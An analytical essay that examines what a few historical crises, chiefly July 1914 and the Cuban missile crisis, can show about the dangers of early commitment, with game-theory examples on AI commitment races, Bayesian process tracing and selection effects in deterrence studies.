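# Drawing lessons about the dangers of commitment from a few historical crises

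## The claim about commitment and the cases used to support it

A commitment is a step that makes it difficult or impossible for an actor to change course later. Governments commit themselves when they sign alliances, issue ultimatums or start to mobilize an army. A commitment becomes lock-in once nobody can undo it in time to matter. Some writers on war, and more recently some AI safety researchers, warn that early and binding commitments can cause disasters that none of the parties wanted. They tend to cite the same few episodes. In the July crisis of 1914, Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia set off mobilizations and declarations of war that drew in most of Europe's great powers within two weeks. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States put a naval quarantine around Cuba to make the Soviet Union withdraw nuclear missiles, and both governments saw a real chance of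 nuclear war. They also cite the nuclear near misses of the Cold War, including false alarms of missile attack, that reportedly came close to nuclear use.

AI researchers care about commitment because a future AI system might alter its own code to bind itself far more firmly than a government can, and might do so before it knows what its rivals have done. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that such systems would have reason to commit as early as possible, but added that this might not turn out to be a big problem.

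### Kennedy and *The Guns of August*

The best-known attempt to apply one of these cases to another is John F. Kennedy's. In 1962, some months before the missile crisis, he read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's popular history of the outbreak of the First World War. In Tuchman's telling, the political leaders of 1914 tried to pull back at the last moment, but their general staffs, "goaded by their relentless timetables", dragged them on. According to Humanities' *The Dramatist* (2012), Kennedy concluded that he should leave both himself and his opponent some options.

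The main source for the story is *Thirteen Days* (1969), a memoir by Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general. *Thirteen Days* describes a conversation on the evening of 23 October, the day after the president announced the quarantine. The president called miscalculation the great danger, brought up Tuchman's book, and said that the powers of 1914 "somehow seemed to tumble into war". He and his aides agreed that neither side wanted to fight over Cuba, but that either might take a step that, for reasons of security, pride or face, would require a response, which would require another, until the two countries were at war.

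*Thirteen Days* is a weak source for the conversation about Tuchman. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, compared the book with the secret tapes of the crisis meetings and, in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, called its account of them "largely fictional". Robert Kennedy portrayed himself as arguing for restraint, but on the tapes he presses for an invasion. None of the errors Stern lists concerns the Tuchman conversation, which took place after a meeting had ended, but an author who misreported the meetings deserves little trust on the exact words of a private talk. The date is also uncertain. According to Humanities, the same four men talked on 26 October, and it was then that the president made his most quoted remark, that he would not let anyone write a comparable book called *The Missiles of October*.

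Better evidence comes from a letter and a memoir. In July 1962, three months before the crisis, Kennedy wrote to the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, that the history of past wars showed "how frequently the failure of communication, misunderstanding and mutual irritation" had mattered. History News Network's *The Book That Stopped an Outbreak of Nuclear War* quotes the letter. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled in a memoir excerpted by the Library of America that Kennedy often cited Tuchman as proof that generals offer a single solution, leaving politicians to choose between doing nothing and accepting an inflexible war plan. Taylor had no obvious motive to invent a story that made generals look bad. The core of the account is therefore sound. Kennedy knew the book, drew from it a warning about miscalculation and rigid plans, and voiced that kind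 of worry both before and during the crisis.

It is much harder to tell whether Tuchman's book changed a decision. Allison (2014) says in *Just How Likely Is Another World War?* that at several points Kennedy adjusted what he was inclined to do to avoid repeating the mistakes of 1914. That fits Stern's reading of the tapes, in which Kennedy overrode nearly all his advisers and secretly agreed to trade American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. But a cautious president who had never read Tuchman might have made the same trade.

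Historians have moved away from Tuchman's explanation. *The Great War*, an essay in The National Interest on the war's origins, calls it "mistaken" but "of considerable value" in 1962, and reports that historians now give more weight to German responsibility. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), even Marc Trachtenberg, who disputes the case for German guilt, doubts that military timetables overwhelmed diplomacy.

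A mistaken reading of history may therefore have helped at a dangerous moment, so a good outcome is not evidence that the reading before it was correct. Lessons drawn from a success don't always help either. A report from the United States Institute of Peace takes up the military historian Eliot Cohen's argument that the missile crisis bred hubris among presidential aides, which helped lead to the disaster in Vietnam.

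### Why actors bind themselves

Binding oneself is often an advantage, and the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Declaring $16,000 to be the limit achieves little, since the seller can guess that the buyer would go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, which is more than the house is worth. A seller who sees the bet, and who would rather sell at $16,000 than keep the house, has to accept, so the buyer gains by giving up the freedom to go higher. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he hit on the idea while reading reviews of a famous book on game theory, then watched it work for five years in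 foreign-aid and military negotiations.

Governments seldom place bets of this sort, but they can stake their reputation or stir up public opinion at home until any concession would look like surrender. These commitments work only if the other side sees and believes them. Robert Kennedy reports that in the conversation about Tuchman, the president also talked about Germany's miscalculation in 1939 and Britain's guarantees to Poland. Germany invaded Poland despite those guarantees.

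The standard model of the danger of commitment is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight at each other. Whoever swerves loses face, and if neither swerves, both die. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in plain view wins, because the other has to swerve or crash. But if both do this at the same moment, neither can swerve and they crash.

Two sides commit at "the same moment" if each acts without knowing of the other's act, even if they act at different times. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by post in a culture where a certain oath binds absolutely. The oath takes effect when the writer signs the letter, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign before hearing from the other, there is no sale, because they have sworn to incompatible prices. Without the delay, the first to sign would have got their price.

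The quarantine of Cuba shows the difference between a commitment and lock-in. Kennedy had announced it to the world and could not easily have dropped it. Although he had bound himself to the demand, he kept some control over the pace. By his brother's account, he moved the line of interception from 800 miles to 500 after the British ambassador suggested giving the Soviet side more time to think. When Soviet ships stopped short of the line the next morning, he ordered the Navy to let them turn back.

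### A worked example

In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gave a version of this claim that is simple enough to calculate. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and each can verify the other's move only after a delay. To work through the example, we can value the resource at 100 and add some payoffs. If both lock in, they fight and each gets 0. If only one does, it takes 60 and the other settles for 40. If neither does, they split the resource evenly.

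| Row party's payoff, column party's payoff | Column locks in 60 | Column stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Row locks in 60 | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| Row stays free | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

The even split is unstable, because a party that expects the other to stay free gains 10 by locking in. Two stable outcomes have one party locking in and the other giving way, but these require some means of settling which party is which. If nothing distinguishes the two, the remaining equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither gains by departing alone) has each lock in with some probability p. That probability must leave the other party indifferent between its options:

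60(1 − p) = 40p + 50(1 − p)

The left side is the average result of locking in, and the right side is the average result of staying free. The solution is p = 0.2, so both players lock in and clash 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), though neither is stupid or malicious. Each averages 48, which is 2 less than if neither could commit. With seventeen independent encounters between different pairs, there is an even chance of at least one clash.

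The 4% rate of clashes depends on the size of the demand. For a demand d between 50 and 100, the same calculation gives p = (d − 50)/50 as the probability of locking in. A demand of 75 raises that probability to one half and the rate of clashes to 25%.

The result also depends on how bad a clash is, and making the clash worse weakens the warning. If each party loses 950 in a clash instead of getting 0, the probability that a party locks in falls to 1% and the probability of a clash falls to one in 10,000. Parties who see the danger clearly hold back more as it grows. Anyone who fears catastrophic commitments therefore has to add an assumption to the game, such as that parties act in haste or misjudge the odds. Kokotajlo adds haste, and argues that the advantage of moving first pushes agents to commit before they have thought the matter through. Kennedy's emphasis on miscalculation also provides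 such an assumption.

An obvious remedy is a conditional commitment to demand 60 unless the other side has also locked in 60. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this is enough, since an opponent who knows that the demand will give way can exploit it by demanding more. The payoffs support this doubt if two conditional demands lead to an even split and a party with a conditional demand gets 40 against an unconditional one. That party then has exactly the same payoffs as one that stayed free, so the temptation to lock in unconditionally is as strong as before.

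The historical cases match this model only loosely. Kennedy feared escalation through visible moves, each a reply to the last, whereas in the model the parties clash because they cannot see each other's moves. The generals Tuchman describes were following plans their staffs had drawn up years earlier. In all three stories actors end up with too little room to turn back, but faster communication would solve the problem with Schelling's letters and might not help when a war plan is rigid.

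### The commitment problem

Political scientists use the confusingly similar term "commitment problem" for nearly the opposite danger, the inability to bind oneself to a deal. This inability can also cause war.

Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and each has an even chance of winning today. Fighting now is then worth 40 to each. But country B is rearming, and in a few years country A's chance of winning will fall to one in five, which would make fighting worth only 10 to A. B would gladly promise A a permanent share of 45, because the remaining 55 is better than the 40 B expects from a war today. Once B is strong, however, it can cut A's share to little more than 10, and nothing today can stop it from doing so. A foresees this and attacks now, although a promise it could believe would have prevented the war and left both countries better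 off.

Over-commitment, where actors have bound themselves too tightly, can be remedied with delay, exit clauses and revocable commitments. A commitment problem instead calls for guarantees that are harder to escape. The wrong diagnosis can therefore make matters worse. For example, a rule that weakened all binding promises would make the clash over the 60% demands less likely but the preventive war more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects credible commitments between AI systems to open new ways both to cooperate and to fight.

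The war of 1914 is used as an example of both too much commitment and too little. In Tuchman's version, mobilization plans bound the powers too tightly. Jervis and colleagues also discuss the common view that Germany fought a preventive war, before Russian rearmament reached its peak in 1917. On that view, the problem was the lack of a Russian promise that Germany could have believed. A writer who cites 1914 as evidence against hasty commitment is therefore assuming Tuchman's reading.

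### What "history shows" can mean

The sentence "history shows that early commitment is dangerous" runs together four propositions.

1. Early commitment can cause disaster.
2. It did cause disaster in a particular case, such as 1914.
3. It causes disaster often, as a share of the occasions on which actors commit early.
4. Acting early would prevent such disasters.

The worked example nearly proves that commitment can be dangerous, without any historical evidence. A real case can add some assurance that governments behave enough like the parties in the model for this possibility to matter.

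The second is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. In the exchange that Jervis and colleagues published, Dale Copeland argues that the German government wanted a continental war in 1914. If he is right, looser mobilization plans might have changed little except when the war began.

For the third, the successes count as much as the failures. In the worked example, exactly one party locks in 32% of the time and gets its way without a fight, so commitment succeeds eight times for every clash. But people don't write histories of successes like the house that sold for $16,000. Somebody who collected only the clashes would find a hasty commitment behind every one, and could easily conclude that such commitments usually end badly.

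The fourth needs a remedy that people could have identified and applied in advance, and it can fail even where the other three hold. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that, more than a century later, "we cannot tell leaders what they should have done" to avoid war in 1914.

Kennedy needed only the first proposition to justify giving Khrushchev more time. If a chain of replies could end in nuclear war, the delay was worth the small sacrifice, whatever had really happened in 1914 and however rarely such chains run to the end. Spending years researching commitments that no AI system has yet made is a greater sacrifice, so the case for it has to rest partly on the third and fourth propositions.

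## Working out what a few cases can establish

The claim that early commitment can cause disaster needs less evidence than the other three. One case is enough, provided that commitment was a cause of the disaster. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, a survey of case methods in research on war, likens a short illustration of this kind to an existence proof in mathematics. If Copeland is right that Germany wanted war in 1914, the July crisis may not be an example of disaster through lock-in, and the claim would need a different case to support it.

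A single case can also refute a sweeping rule. Kennedy publicly committed himself to getting the missiles out of Cuba, and no war followed, so a binding demand does not always lead to war, even between nuclear powers. But the same case is almost no evidence against the claim that such demands usually end badly.

To show that early commitment often causes disaster, a writer needs a sample of cases of early commitment, including those that ended well. To show that it caused a particular war, the writer needs a comparison with similar crises, or evidence from inside the crisis such as minutes, orders and private letters. To show that acting early would have prevented the war, the writer needs evidence about the remedy, for instance that some government tried it elsewhere or that someone could have seen the need for it at the time. Extensive documents on July 1914 may settle what caused that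 war, but they give little evidence of how often early commitment leads to war.

It also matters what a crisis is a case of. Levy points out that political scientists now treat different aspects of the Cuban missile crisis as cases of coercive diplomacy, crisis management and so on, rather than treating the crisis as a case in itself. The July crisis contains an ultimatum, several mobilizations and, on some accounts, a preventive war. A writer looking for lock-in during that month could find several cases or none, depending on how they define it.

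### Counting crises

Suppose a researcher finds five crises in which governments committed themselves early, and one ended in war. The observed share is 20%, but very different underlying rates could have produced it. If early commitment led to war 20% of the time, the probability of exactly one war in five crises would be 0.41. At a rate of 5% it would be 0.20, and at 50% it would be 0.16.

We can estimate the rate by starting from a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely before we look at the record. We then weight each rate by how well it predicts one war in five crises. The weighted average is (wars + 1)/(crises + 2), which here is 2/7, or about 0.29. The 95% interval, which contains the true rate with probability 0.95 on these assumptions, runs from about 0.04 to 0.64. So early commitment might lead to war in one crisis out of 25, or in nearly two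 out of three. With ten wars in fifty crises, which is the same share, the interval would narrow to about 0.11 to 0.33.

With only five crises, the estimate also depends heavily on judgment calls. Someone who began by expecting war in one crisis out of ten might use (wars + 1)/(crises + 10) instead. For one war in five crises, that lowers the estimate from 0.29 to 0.13, whereas for ten wars in fifty it lowers the estimate only from 0.21 to 0.18. Classifying a border clash after one of the other four crises as a war would raise the original estimate from 0.29 to 0.43.

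All this assumes that the crises are independent, and real crises aren't. The crises of the Cold War involved the same two main adversaries, often with the same weapons and some of the same officials, and leaders carried lessons from one to the next. Kennedy's thoughts about 1914 link two of the standard examples directly. When crises have this much in common, each new one partly repeats what the earlier ones already showed. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

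n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Even a small correlation between the outcomes of any two crises greatly reduces how much information a set of crises provides about the general rate of war. Suppose that war follows one crisis in five, and that learning of a war in one crisis raises the chance of war in another from 20% to 26.5%. The correlation is then about 0.08, and fifty crises provide only as much information about the general rate as ten independent ones. Collecting more crises of the same kind would hardly help, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would provide only as much information as about twelve independent ones.

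| Record | Estimated rate of war | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 war in 5 independent crises | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| 10 wars in 50 independent crises | 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| 10 wars in 50 crises worth only 10 independent ones | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.52 |

Remembered lessons can also change the rate. If leaders grow more careful after each scare, or more reckless after each success, an average over the whole record may describe neither the early crises nor the next one. *Precluding rare outcomes by predicting their absence* (2019) makes the related point that the causes researchers identify for one revolution, economic crash or nuclear disaster often do not carry over to others. There are separate problems in how crises get into the record and in what to conclude from a record with no disasters.

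### Learning from a single event

Organizations often can't wait for a large sample. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, describe two ways to learn without one. An organization can experience a rare event more richly, by examining many aspects of it from several points of view. Or it can simulate experience it never had, for example by working through imagined histories.

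*The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* judges both methods by their validity and reliability. Validity is the extent to which people can use what they learn for understanding, prediction and control, and reliability is the extent to which their understanding of the experience is public, stable and shared. A lesson can have one without the other. Tuchman's account of 1914, which Kennedy and his aides seem to have shared, was fairly reliable in this sense but probably not valid.

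Simulation has a similar weakness. A government may learn how its own officials behave under pressure by running a war game a hundred times, but the repetition can't correct a false assumption about the enemy that the designers built into the game.

### Evidence from inside a case

Process tracing is political scientists' term for the systematic study of evidence from inside a case. A researcher works out what each explanation implies about the steps that led to the outcome, then looks for evidence that is more likely under one explanation than another. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) uses four tests to classify such evidence and illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze". In the story, someone drugs a stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton, a racehorse disappears, and its trainer dies of a blow to the head.

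An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible. Failing the test nearly rules it out, but passing gives it only weak support, because other explanations may predict the same evidence. For example, a suspect named Simpson had a stick that could have killed the trainer. This keeps him under suspicion but is weak evidence of guilt, because many innocent people carry sticks.

In a smoking-gun test, the evidence would be very surprising unless the explanation were true. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, but not finding it counts for less, because a true explanation often leaves no such trace. Collier treats the curry in the mutton as a smoking gun for a plot that began in the trainer's household, because only someone there could have added it to hide the taste of the opium. The same clue is a hoop test that Simpson fails, since he had no control over what was served for dinner.

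Suppose a government mobilized its army, attacked within days, and said afterwards that its war plan had left it no choice. Lock-in may have driven the decision, or the ruler may have wanted the war and would have attacked anyway. Lock-in can be the explanation only if someone convinced the ruler before the attack that the army could not stop, so checking for this is a hoop test. A smoking gun would be a private note from the night before the attack in which the ruler asks to halt the army and the chief of staff refuses.

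Both tests depend on a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true divided by its probability if the explanation is false. Suppose that a search of the archives would turn up such a note with probability 0.4 if lock-in drove the decision, and 0.05 if it did not. The ratio is 0.4/0.05 = 8, so finding the note multiplies the earlier odds by 8. Even odds become 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Someone who had given lock-in a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, ends up at 2 to 1, or 67%.

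A search that finds nothing also has a likelihood ratio, here 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63, which lowers a probability of 50% to 39%. The drop is modest because the figure of 0.4 already allows for rulers who never wrote such a note and for archives that burned. If the archive were complete and the ruler wrote everything down, an empty search would lower the probability much further.

The table gives illustrative probabilities for all four of Collier's tests.

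| Test | Probability of the evidence if lock-in drove the decision | Probability if it did not | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Smoking gun | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.63 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.05 |

With these numbers, failing the hoop test weakens the case for lock-in exactly as much as finding the smoking gun strengthens it. Collier warns against treating the categories as rigid. In his example, the trainer was carrying an odd surgical knife. The knife is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if such knives are extremely rare, but a straw in the wind if they are only somewhat unusual.

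Most of the trouble comes from the second probability, which assumes the explanation is false. *A p-value for Process Tracing and other N=1 Studies* (2023) points out that someone can always imagine a rival cause that would have produced even the strongest smoking-gun evidence. A ruler who wanted war and expected an inquiry afterwards might have staged the exchange with the chief of staff. If that possibility raises the second probability from 0.05 to 0.2, the ratio drops from 8 to 2. The same suspicion applies to any memoir by a participant with a reputation to protect, including Robert Kennedy's.

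Rival explanations can also both be true. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) warns that when rivals work independently of each other, confirming one does not test the other. A government could have wanted a war and also been unable to stop its trains. Proof that it wanted the war would not by itself show that the trains made no difference.

When there are several pieces of evidence, the researcher multiplies their ratios, so disagreements about individual ratios compound quickly. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, work through an invented study of why a democracy broke down. Nine pieces of evidence favor one explanation and three favor its rival. One researcher gives an incriminating memo, one of the nine, a ratio of 50 and every other piece a ratio of 5 for the explanation it favors. The combined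 ratio is 156,250. A colleague who gives the memo a ratio of 2 and the other pieces 1.5 gets about 15. If both start from even odds, the first is all but certain and the second is 94% confident, although they have read the same documents and agree on which explanation each one favors.

López and colleagues propose using only the count. They treat the twelve pieces as draws from a larger pool of evidence the researcher might have found. They compare how likely a nine-to-three split would be if most of the pool favored the first explanation with how likely it would be if at least half favored the rival. With uniform priors like the one used above for wars, the ratio is about 21. On the assumption most favorable to the rival, that the pool is evenly divided, the ratio is 2.7.

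This takes less judgment, but it also discards knowledge, since a confession and a rumor each count as one unless the researcher weights them differently. The calculation also assumes that the search was equally likely to find a given piece of evidence whichever side it supported, which is probably untrue if the researcher went into the archive looking for rigid timetables.

Multiplying ratios also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent. Say two officials report the same refusal by the chief of staff, and each report alone has a ratio of 8. If the second official merely copied the first, the combined ratio is still 8, not 8 × 8 = 64.

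In *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett (2022) relays the argument for using numbers, which is that researchers had to make these judgments anyway and Bayesian analysis makes them explicit. That seems right, as long as readers understand that a ratio of 8 reflects somebody's assumptions. A historian who can't decide whether a note is twice or twenty times as likely under lock-in has at least learned how little they can conclude from it.

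### Choosing a case for a purpose

Levy sorts case studies by purpose. An idiographic study explains one event for its own sake, as most histories of 1914 do. A hypothesis-generating study uses an event to suggest a general claim, while a hypothesis-testing study checks a claim against events that could have contradicted it. A plausibility probe is a preliminary check on whether an idea deserves fuller research. Levy counts brief illustrations as plausibility probes, and quotes a colleague who said the label was everybody's favorite "because it is a cop-out". A sentence about 1914 in an essay on AI is this kind of illustration, so it can't test the essay's claim.

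When a case is used to test a theory, the choice of case largely determines how much we can learn from the result. Success counts most where the theory looked likely to fail, and failure counts most where it looked sure to succeed. Levy's example is Graham Allison's 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis. If governments ever act as single rational actors, they should do so when survival is at stake and a few leaders are in charge. The evidence from the crisis contradicted many of that model's predictions, which weakened the model far more than the same result from a routine budget dispute would have.

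By this reasoning, 1914 is one of the easiest tests for the theory that rigid commitments cause wars, because the war plans were elaborate, the timetables were short and alliances tied the powers together. If lock-in explains the war, confidence in the theory should rise only a little, but if it doesn't, the theory becomes much more doubtful. A much harder test would be whether early commitments pushed leaders into war in a crisis where they had flexible plans, plenty of time and good communications.

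Levy also suggests looking at the crises in the decade before 1914, none of which led to a general European war. The powers and many of the alliances were the same, and the general staffs were already planning for war. This comparison can't rule out that rigid plans contributed to the war, but anyone who blames the plans has to explain what else had changed by July 1914.

### The dispute over small samples

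The sociologist Stanley Lieberson argued in the early 1990s that the usual method of comparing a few cases assumes that causes work with certainty. Suppose that rigid plans raise the chance of war in a crisis from 10% to 30%. A researcher compares two crises that both involved rigid plans, one that ended in war and one that didn't. By the standard rule, a factor present in both can't explain the different outcomes, so the researcher rules out rigid plans as a cause, although they tripled the risk of war in each crisis.

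Even a better-chosen pair, one crisis with rigid plans and one without, usually teaches the researcher almost nothing, because both crises end the same way 66% of the time. In 27% of pairs, war breaks out only in the crisis with rigid plans. In the remaining 7%, it breaks out only in the crisis without them, which would lead the researcher to the wrong conclusion.

The political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba argued in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994) that qualitative research has to follow the same logic of inference as statistics. They held that a researcher with more possible causes than observations can't tell the causes apart and needs more observations.

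Case-study scholars reply that a single case contains many observations. Levy recounts that the psychologist Donald Campbell, who had helped make the objection to single cases in the 1960s, withdrew it in 1975. Campbell had come to think that a theory built to explain one feature of a culture also predicts dozens of others, which a researcher can check. Process tracing uses the same idea. If lock-in caused a war, researchers should find evidence of it in who knew about the timetables, who asked for changes and what answers they got. The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since King, Keohane and Verba themselves advise researchers to draw out as many implications of a theory as possible.

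The reply can support a claim about what caused a single war, but not about how often such wars occur. Evidence from inside a case also depends on knowledge of other cases. Levy notes that a causal chain is most convincing when each link rests on a regularity that researchers have confirmed elsewhere. For example, we need to know something about how rulers usually treat their generals before we can believe that a general's refusal would have stopped a ruler.

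### Common mistakes

If someone gets the idea that timetables cause wars from reading about 1914, and then cites 1914 as evidence, the case could not have counted against the idea. Statisticians avoid this problem by fitting a model to one part of the data and testing it on the rest. Levy applies the same rule to cases, since each one used to build a theory leaves one fewer to test it. There are few great-power wars, so the cases can run out quickly. Aspects of the same crisis that played no part in forming the idea can still test it, for instance evidence from a newly opened archive. A reader can catch the mistake by asking where the hypothesis came from and whether whoever proposed it ever named a finding that would have counted against it.

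Having more explanations than cases is harder to notice, because a writer usually presents only the explanation that fits. For example, a writer might compare five crises, one of which ended in war, on ten yes-or-no features, such as whether there was an ultimatum or whether the leader was new in office. Even if a coin toss decided every feature, there would be a 48% chance that at least one would distinguish the war from all four other crises. With twenty features, the chance would be 72%. The remedy is to list the other features the writer could have picked and see how many fit the outcome equally well.

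Policymakers often choose the most vivid historical case before anyone has listed the alternatives. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of troops to the South. Khong argued that officials used analogies to judge what was at stake, how likely a policy was to succeed and what the dangers were, not just to justify decisions they had already made. The Korean War was especially influential. Officials took it as a sign that American troops could save South Vietnam, but also that too much force against North Vietnam might bring in China, which helps to explain why President Johnson escalated gradually.

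George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that the United States had a United Nations mandate in Korea, along with a stable local government and an open invasion to repel. He thought France's 1954 defeat in Vietnam was the closer parallel. Khong found that officials tended to choose analogies for their surface resemblance to the present, and to keep them after others had pointed out the differences.

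During the missile crisis, Kennedy and his advisers drew on different historical analogies. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told the president that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, and pressed for an attack. Opponents of a surprise air strike compared it to Pearl Harbor. The president had 1914 in mind. Accepting one of these comparisons more or less meant accepting a policy. Before relying on a historical case, it helps to name the case an opponent would choose and to say which facts about the present make one's own a better guide. If the only reason to prefer a case is that it is more famous, it shows only that such things can happen.

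## Correcting for how crises enter the record

When a promise to defend an ally deters every possible attacker, there is no crisis for historians to study. The same is true when a demand is so firm that the other side quietly gives way. Crises therefore show us mainly the commitments that somebody was willing to test. Studying more crises doesn't solve this problem, because a larger sample would still leave out the commitments that nobody tested.

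Political scientists distinguish general deterrence, which prevents a challenge, from immediate deterrence, which stops an attack after a rival has made a challenge. Every crisis begins with a failure of general deterrence. If whatever causes that failure also affects how the crisis ends, a sample of crises has a selection effect, and comparisons between them can mislead even when the historical research is careful.

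### How challengers select themselves

According to the classical theory of deterrence, a threat works better the more credible it is, meaning the more the other side expects the threatener to act on it. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argued that we should expect the reverse among crises. Only very determined challengers take on a defender whom everyone expects to fight, so the most credible threats should fail most often.

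In an invented example, a hundred governments each want a neighbor's province, worth 50 to them, and a larger power may protect the neighbor. A government that challenges the protector gets the province if the protector gives way. If the protector resists, the challenger can back down in public, in which case its leaders lose 20, or it can fight. Eighty governments are opportunists, for whom a war would be far worse than backing down. The other twenty are determined and would lose only 5 on balance from a war.

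If the protector has made no firm commitment, it might resist 30% of the time. An opportunist then expects 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 20 = 29 from a challenge, and all hundred governments challenge. When the protector resists, the challenger backs down 80% of the time.

A firm commitment might raise the chance of resistance to 80%. An opportunist now expects 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 20 = −6 and does not challenge, while a determined government expects 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 5 = 6 and still does. Only determined governments now challenge, so every challenger who meets resistance fights. The commitment has prevented 80 out of 100 challenges, but a historian who looks only at crises will find that resistance usually works for uncommitted protectors and never for committed ones.

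In Fearon's account, the defender reasons similarly. A defender who faces a determined challenger has little to gain from bluffing, so any threat it makes is probably sincere. A bluff may well work against a likely opportunist, which makes threats easier to make and less believable. Credible threats and determined opponents therefore tend to occur in the same crises.

This is a correlation across crises, and Fearon says that credibility does not cause the failures. Within any one crisis, a more credible threat should still work better than a less credible one. Fearon argues that this effect is too small to offset the challenger's greater determination and erase the pattern, because the challenger had already taken the defender's likely resistance into account before starting the crisis and so learns little from the threat.

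The invented numbers also show that a commitment can prevent most challenges and still increase the number of wars. Without the commitment, the hundred governments take 70 provinces unopposed and fight 6 wars. With it, they take 4 provinces and fight 16 wars, because the protector now resists determined governments that it would otherwise mostly have given way to.

Fearon illustrates the argument with two crises in which Germany yielded only to the less believable threat. In the Venezuelan dispute of 1902–1903, Germany sent gunboats to collect debts after inquiries in Washington led its diplomats to expect no American resistance. The United States then massed a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although it is doubtful that President Theodore Roosevelt would have gone to war. In 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia knowing that Russia might fight.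 Russia's military preparations convinced German leaders that it would fight, but did not stop them.

These two crises differ in many ways besides what Germany expected, and historians disagree about how seriously leaders in Berlin and Vienna took the risk of war with Russia. The comparison illustrates how the selection effect could operate, but is weak evidence that it did.

### The dispute over 58 crises

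Fearon tried to explain a disagreement over how often deterrence works. Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, defended their study of 58 crises between 1885 and 1983. In each, one state threatened another and a third state threatened to defend the target. By their count, the defender's threat succeeded in 34 crises, or 59%. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, reviewed most of the same crises, accepted only about ten as real tests of deterrence, and found at most two successes.

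Even those two cases were doubtful. An American warning was credited with keeping Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964, and an Egyptian one with keeping Israel from attacking Syria in May 1967. Huth and Russett rejected the first because the United States had threatened only to suspend economic aid, and the second because Israel attacked Syria in June.

The two teams used nearly the same definition of deterrence but required different evidence of what governments intended. Huth and Russett relied on visible behavior such as public threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein required documents or other historical evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack and that the defender meant to fight. When the Soviet Union put pressure on Turkey in 1946, Huth and Russett counted a threat of force because British intelligence had reported Soviet military movements. Lebow and Stein excluded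 the case, citing historians who saw the pressure as purely diplomatic.

Fearon pointed out that Lebow and Stein had kept only the crises in which both sides were serious, which are exactly the ones in which his argument predicts failure. Their low count of successes is unlikely to be bad luck, since a random draw of ten of the 58 crises would include two or fewer successes less than 2% of the time. But the low count supports Fearon only loosely, because the two teams also disagreed about how some crises had ended.

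Lebow and Stein instead thought that leaders with a strong motive to challenge tend to ignore warnings or react violently to them. Both accounts predict that determined challengers will press on, so a low success rate is consistent with both. Evidence of what the challenger expected beforehand might distinguish them. A government that foresaw resistance and accepted the risk fits Fearon's account, while one that dismissed repeated warnings and was then astonished fits Lebow and Stein's.

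A year earlier, Achen and Snidal (1989) had attacked studies of crises more broadly in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*. They valued case studies as a source of ideas, but argued that the tests of deterrence in several well-known books were so biased as to be useless. A sample of failures cannot show how often deterrence succeeds. They also noted that the results depend heavily on the rule for choosing cases. When Communist China shelled the Nationalist-held island of Quemoy in 1958, the United States backed the defenders and no invasion followed. One study counted this as a success for deterrence, another as a failure, and a third left it out as not acute enough.

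The first two codings of Quemoy are compatible if we separate general from immediate deterrence. General deterrence failed when the shelling began, but immediate deterrence may have succeeded, since no invasion followed. Neither "deterrence failed" nor "deterrence worked" fully describes the crisis.

Lebow and Stein argued in their defense that a large data set is useless if its entries are wrong. To count a crisis as a success for deterrence, a researcher has to know that the challenger would otherwise have attacked. Troop movements alone don't prove this, because governments move troops for many reasons. A researcher who counts every bluff as a prevented attack will greatly exaggerate what deterrence achieves.

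Huth and Russett answered that documents on intentions don't exist for a number of the crises. They also objected to the requirement that the defender have shown resolve. Resolve is supposed to make deterrence succeed, so a researcher who includes it in the definition of a deterrence attempt can no longer test whether it does. They conceded that a sample of serious challengers suits Lebow and Stein's own question of whether strong motives lead leaders to misjudge risks.

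That concession seems right. Lebow and Stein's collection of determined challengers is useful for studying how such people treat warnings, but it can't show how often warnings or commitments keep the peace.

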